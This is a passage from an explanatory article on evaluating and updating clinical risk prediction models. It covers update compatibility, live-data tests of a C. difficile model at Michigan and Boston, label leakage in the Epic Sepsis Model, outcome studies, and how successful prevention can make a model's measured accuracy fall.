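Some repairs, such as replacing orders with administrations, require a new version of the model. If clinicians already use the old version, the new one may be more accurate overall but make mistakes on patients whom the old one ranked correctly. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, propose a measure of how much correct behaviour an update preserves. Like the AUROC, it uses pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without:

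rank-based compatibility = pairs that both models rank correctly / pairs that the old model ranks correctly

In their example, 11 patients form 30 such pairs. The old model ranks 26 correctly and the new one 28, so the AUROC rises from 0.87 to 0.93. But the new model misranks one of the 26 pairs that the old model ranked correctly, so its compatibility is 25/26, or 0.96. An earlier measure counted patients whom both models classified correctly, but its result depended on the threshold developers chose for each model.

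Equal AUROCs do not guarantee high compatibility. If the new model's AUROC is at least as high as the old model's, the lowest possible compatibility is (old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) / old AUROC. If both models had an AUROC of 0.78, close to Michigan's, compatibility could be as low as 0.72, meaning the new model would reverse 28% of the pairs the old one ranked correctly.

To train more compatible updates, the three researchers added a penalty for such reversals to the usual training objective. They tested this on data from 8,577 intensive care patients, using an old model built from 1,000 patients' records and updates built from another 5,000. In one representative setting, compatibility was 0.966 with the penalty and 0.947 for the best of the standard updates, a difference of 0.019 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.035).

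The AUROC was 0.009 lower with the penalty. The difference was not statistically significant (−0.030 to 0.011), but it is nearly as large as the entire performance gap at Michigan, so improving compatibility may lower the AUROC. It is unclear how much clinicians would notice a difference of 0.019, because the researchers did not test the models with users.

The problem does not arise during silent deployment, because no clinician relies on the model's rankings yet. That makes silent deployment the best time to correct the inputs and retrain the model.

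## Later tests: a second hospital, a sepsis model and use in patient care

Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston has its own version of the infection model, and researchers there and at Michigan also ran it on live data. *Prospective evaluation of data-driven models to predict daily risk of Clostridioides difficile* (Kamineni, Ötleş and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUROC of 0.744 (95% interval 0.707 to 0.781) on archived data and 0.748 (0.707 to 0.791) on live data. At Michigan, the AUROC had fallen by 0.011.

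The Boston model has 799 features rather than 8,070, because the team discarded more to save computing time. The archived data covered 18,030 encounters from May to October 2019, with 138 infections, and the live data covered 13,712 from the same months of 2021, with 119. The positive predictive value rose from 2.1% to 3.5%, whereas Michigan's had fallen. But the model flagged very few infected patients, about 19 of the 138 in 2019 and 25 of the 119 in 2021, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

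The evidence from Boston is weaker than Kamineni and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the models at both hospitals were robust to dataset shift. If the two periods are treated as independent samples, the interval for the AUROC's rise of 0.004 runs from about −0.05 to 0.06, so the data are quite compatible with a true fall as large as Michigan's. A model's measured performance doesn't have to drop when the model goes live, but the true change in performance may not have differed between the two hospitals.

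The Boston comparison also can't separate the effects of time and infrastructure, because the team does not report extracting the 2021 encounters again from the archive. The result would have been the same if the live feed had lowered the AUROC by 0.020 while the 2021 patients were easier to rank, raising it by 0.024. The archived period came before the pandemic and the live period during it, so the patients probably changed somewhat.

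### Sepsis predictions that follow the doctor's suspicion

A model can also score well on live data but add little to what doctors already know. This is a particular risk with sepsis, because doctors often begin treating it before the patient meets the formal definition.

Wiens was the senior researcher on *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), which examined the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic built this penalised logistic regression from the pooled data of three health organisations, not including Michigan. It produces a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and Michigan alerted clinicians when the score reached six. The study used 77,582 encounters from October 2018 to December 2020, and sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%).

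The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient met either of two official definitions. One is the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The other, from the agency that runs Medicare, requires two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. The researchers treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had recognised the illness. In 84.8% of sepsis encounters, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition.

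They then calculated the model's performance with three different cut-off times.

| Predictions included | AUROC (95% interval) | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 (0.86 to 0.87) | 16% | 79% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 (0.61 to 0.63) | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and any sign of recognition | 0.47 (0.46 to 0.48) | 5% | 20% |

With the strictest cut-off, the positive predictive value was about the same as the 4.9% rate of sepsis among all patients, so flagging patients at random would have worked about as well.

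Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, so at 10:20 the score rises from 4 to 9. The patient meets the definition of sepsis at 11:00. An evaluation that includes every prediction before 11:00 counts the rise as a warning 40 minutes in advance, even though the doctor had already ordered treatment. Researchers call this label leakage. The way the model was trained may have contributed to it. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers had defined the onset of sepsis as the time when the clinician intervened.

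This is a fault in the timing of the evaluation, not a case of dataset shift. Kamran and colleagues used scores that the model had already produced in routine operation, and the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.47 without any change in the data feed. The problem also differs from hindsight in archived data, where a record contains information that arrived after the prediction. Here the antibiotic order was available to the model in time, but the doctor who wrote it already had that information, so a faster or more faithful pipeline would not help.

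Some of the drop is probably because less information is available earlier in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of recognition and 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders from the current stay. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of recognition, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. As a rough guide, 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop could come from having to predict earlier, and the remaining 0.06 from the Epic model's dependence on clinicians' orders.

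The figure of 0.47 is also strangely low, since a model with no information should score 0.5. Differences in how long patients were observed may explain this. Kamran and colleagues judged each encounter by its highest score before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, which leaves time for about 15 scores. Stays without sepsis lasted a median of 86 hours, enough for more than 250. If the researchers counted all of those scores, the patients without sepsis had many more chances to reach a high one by accident. The model might then rank patients somewhat better at any given moment than 0.47 implies, though the comparison model's 0.51 suggests that it would still perform poorly after correcting for this.

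Published AUROCs for this version of the model range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Differences between hospitals may explain part of that range, but Kamran and colleagues got an even wider range at a single hospital by changing the cut-off.

In reply, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and a reduction of about 40 minutes in the time to antibiotics, without an increase in antibiotic use. These results are relevant because an alert can help even after a doctor has begun to suspect sepsis. Lactate was the first of the four orders in 47% of encounters with sepsis, so an alert between the lactate test and the antibiotics might still speed up treatment. But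 Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics. The benefit may depend on the workflow, as Epic's reply implies. The reply does not contradict the finding about predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis.

Epic has also replaced the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes version 2, released in November 2022, as a set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own data. In a 2026 statement reported by the journalist Anuja Vaidya, Epic responded to a wider review of its models. It said that most of the studies concerned the first generation, and that researchers had independently validated the current sepsis model at four health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that validation, which covered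 227,091 encounters and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, with a low positive predictive value and many alerts. Those AUROCs alone don't show whether the new version predicts sepsis early enough, because the old version also reached 0.87 when its late predictions were counted.

### The infection model in patient care

Wiens's group later measured outcomes for its own infection model. *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* (Tang, Shepard and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,046 encounters at Michigan from September 2021 to August 2022, before the model guided care, with 40,515 from January to December 2023, after it did. The study excluded the four months between, when the hospital was introducing the system.

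Each morning before ward rounds, the model scored every eligible patient who had been in hospital for more than a day. A patient whose score passed the threshold counted as high-risk for the rest of the stay. The team set the threshold at the 91st percentile of past scores. In a simulation on historical data, this threshold caught 31% of infections, and flagged patients were five times as likely as average to become infected. A lower threshold would have caught more infections but also produced more alerts, and the team wanted no more than about five alerts a week on each unit.

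In ten units where the infection had been common, a high score triggered two alerts when the patient's doctor or other main practitioner opened the record. One prompted the practitioner to enter a nursing order for a sign telling everyone who entered the room to wash with soap and water, since alcohol gel does not kill the bacterium's spores. The other listed suggestions for making the patient less susceptible, such as stopping unnecessary antibiotics or acid-suppressing drugs. Pharmacists throughout the hospital saw a high-risk flag in the list they already used for reviewing medications. On working days, physicians on the study team also reviewed the records of the patients at highest risk and contacted their care teams.

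The adjusted rate of CDI was 5.76 per 10,000 patient-days before and 5.65 after, a difference of −0.11 (95% interval −1.43 to 1.18; P = .85). The unadjusted rate rose from 4.98 to 5.65. The earlier year had more COVID-19 patients, many of whom had no recent hospital stays or recorded chronic illness and so had a lower risk of CDI. Tang and colleagues matched encounters from the two years on age, location, recent hospital stays and other characteristics. This raised the earlier rate by 0.78, about seven times the difference between the adjusted rates. They accept that some confounding may remain.

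**The alerts could not have prevented many infections.** If the measures prevented 30% of infections among flagged patients, and those patients accounted for 31% of all infections, the total would fall by 0.30 × 0.31 = 9.3%. This ignores any infections that those patients would have passed on. At the adjusted earlier rate, the hospital would have expected about 151 infections in 2023, so a 9.3% reduction means 14 fewer. The interval runs from about 37 fewer to 31 more, so the study could not show whether the programme was useful. The result would have been statistically significant only if the measures had prevented roughly three quarters of the infections among flagged patients.

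Tang and colleagues expected a 95% chance of detecting an effect if the measures were at least 30% effective, which seems much too optimistic. If the 30% refers to infections among flagged patients, the width of the final interval implies a chance of about 13%. Even if all infections had fallen by 30%, the chance would have been only about 74%.

The evidence on what staff did with the alerts is more informative. Six of the 17 practitioners the team interviewed said they tended to ignore the alerts, and ten could not remember what the alerts contained. The project sent each practitioner only one or two alerts a week, but they already received an estimated six to eight others a day that required a response. Handwashing also depended on the practitioner placing the order, a nurse putting up the sign, and everyone entering the room following it. If each step happened half the time, only one visit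 in eight would go as planned. Observers on the wards found that few staff followed the signs, and one physician assistant pointed out that there was no sink right outside the room.

The pharmacists had a much easier task, since the flag only helped them decide whose drugs to review first. All seven pharmacists the team interviewed had contacted care teams because of the flag, and six said it did not disrupt their work. Use of piperacillin-tazobactam, a broad-spectrum antibiotic, fell from 59.2 to 49.6 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days. It fell by 16.8% (95% interval 8.0% to 24.6%) among flagged patients and did not change significantly among the others. Use of ampicillin-sulbactam and clindamycin also fell.

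This is the most encouraging result of the study, but the model may not have caused all of the drop. Other efforts to reduce antibiotic use were under way at the same time. Piperacillin-tazobactam use fell 16.3% across the whole hospital, almost as much as among flagged patients, which suggests that use among unflagged patients may have fallen as well. Some doctors may also have switched to cefepime with metronidazole, a common alternative. Use of that combination rose from 9.0 to 11.0 days per 1,000, although the increase was not statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of outcomes it tested.

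Tang and colleagues chose not to randomise because one patient's infection affects the risk to others, and staff who move between wards would carry new habits with them. The study also did not measure some effects. The team learned informally that some nurses used the alerts to avoid assigning the same nurse to both a patient with CDI and a patient at high risk of it.

### When prevention makes a model look worse

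Once clinicians act on the scores, the hospital can no longer measure the model's performance as cleanly as it could during silent deployment. Lenert and colleagues warned in 2019 that a model's success could make it appear to deteriorate, and *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same problem for models that predict septic shock.

The five invented patients from the first section show how strong the effect can be. The two who would become infected have predicted risks of 0.9 and 0.4, the other three have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Suppose staff prevent the infection in the patient with a risk of 0.9, and all the predictions stay the same. The only infected patient left has a risk of 0.4, which is higher than the risks of two of the four uninfected patients, so the AUROC falls to 0.50. The Brier score rises from 0.144 to 0.304.

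In Michigan's case, preventing 30% of infections among flagged patients would lower the measured sensitivity from 31% to about 24%, because the model would have missed a larger share of the infections that remain. A monitoring team could mistake this for a decline in the model's performance and retrain or withdraw a model that was working.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) reproduced the effect by simulation in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. They took a published model and its patient data, assigned extra treatment to some of the flagged patients, and erased the bad outcome in some of those cases. The AUROC fell further when treatment followed alerts more often and when the treatment worked better.

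They also propose a correction. For the positive predictive value it is:

corrected value = observed value − (change in the overall outcome rate caused by the model / share of patients flagged)

In the example, a threshold of 0.45 flags two of the five patients. After preventive treatment, neither becomes infected, so the observed value is 0. Using the model lowers the infection rate from 2/5 to 1/5, a change of −0.2, and the share of patients flagged is 0.4. The corrected value is 0 − (−0.2 / 0.4) = 0.5, the same 50% as before anyone intervened.

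It is hard to know how much the model changed the outcome rate. Ansari and colleagues estimate the change from the effect of the treatment and from how many more patients receive it after deployment. This requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome. Their method also assumes that each patient gets only one prediction and that the model influences care only through alerts. The infection model, however, makes a new prediction every day, and the Michigan estimate of its effect is compatible with both a benefit and a harm. A hospital could instead hide the scores of randomly chosen patients and measure the model's performance on them, but Ansari and colleagues note that this becomes hard to justify ethically once the model is part of standard care.

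Deployment can also make a harmful model look accurate. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outlook, some may die for lack of it, which would seem to confirm the predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines when a model can stay accurate after deployment and still do harm, and finds that ranking patients less accurately after deployment may even be a sign of benefit.

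### Accuracy and benefit to patients

In April 2026, Wiens and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto published a short piece in *Nature Medicine*, *Is AI actually improving healthcare?* According to the summary in Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, they argue that most research measures how algorithms perform on archived or tightly controlled data, and that technical success does not guarantee that clinicians will use a tool or that it will work. They think research funding may favour novelty and performance figures over tests of clinical impact. They call for more randomised trials and prospective studies, measuring outcomes that matter to patients, monitoring after deployment, and stronger standards for reporting and regulation.

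According to *AI in healthcare: adoption rises, evidence lags* (2026), an article on the news site ICT&health, Wiens sees considerable promise in AI tools and does not want to slow innovation, but is concerned that hospitals are adopting the tools faster than anyone evaluates them. The article cites a 2025 study led by Paige Nong in which about 65% of US hospitals used AI-assisted predictive tools, and only two thirds of those had checked the tools' accuracy. Wiens also points out that researchers often study whether clinicians find a tool helpful but not whether patients benefit. Software that writes up consultations, for example, seems to reduce doctors' paperwork, but its effects on their reasoning and on care are less clear.

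Figures for approved devices support the complaint. In *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, Shroff (2026) reports that 34 of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration had links to registered prospective trials, and that researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

The trials that Wiens and Goldenberg want would have to be very large for a rare outcome such as CDI. Judging by the interval in Tang and colleagues' study, an 80% chance of detecting a 9% reduction in CDI would take about twelve times as many patient-days as the study had, so Michigan would need about twelve years of data on each side of the comparison. A trial that randomised whole hospitals could be quicker, and staff would be less likely to carry habits between wards being compared, but each hospital would need a locally trained model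 and a working live feed.

More common outcomes are easier to study, and some results are favourable. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes an evaluation by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically called a hospital's rapid response team. The system was associated with more team activations and fewer inpatient deaths, though other changes in care may have contributed. The alert went straight to people whose job was to respond to it, whereas Michigan's handwashing alert had to pass through a busy practitioner and then a nurse before it could lead to any handwashing.
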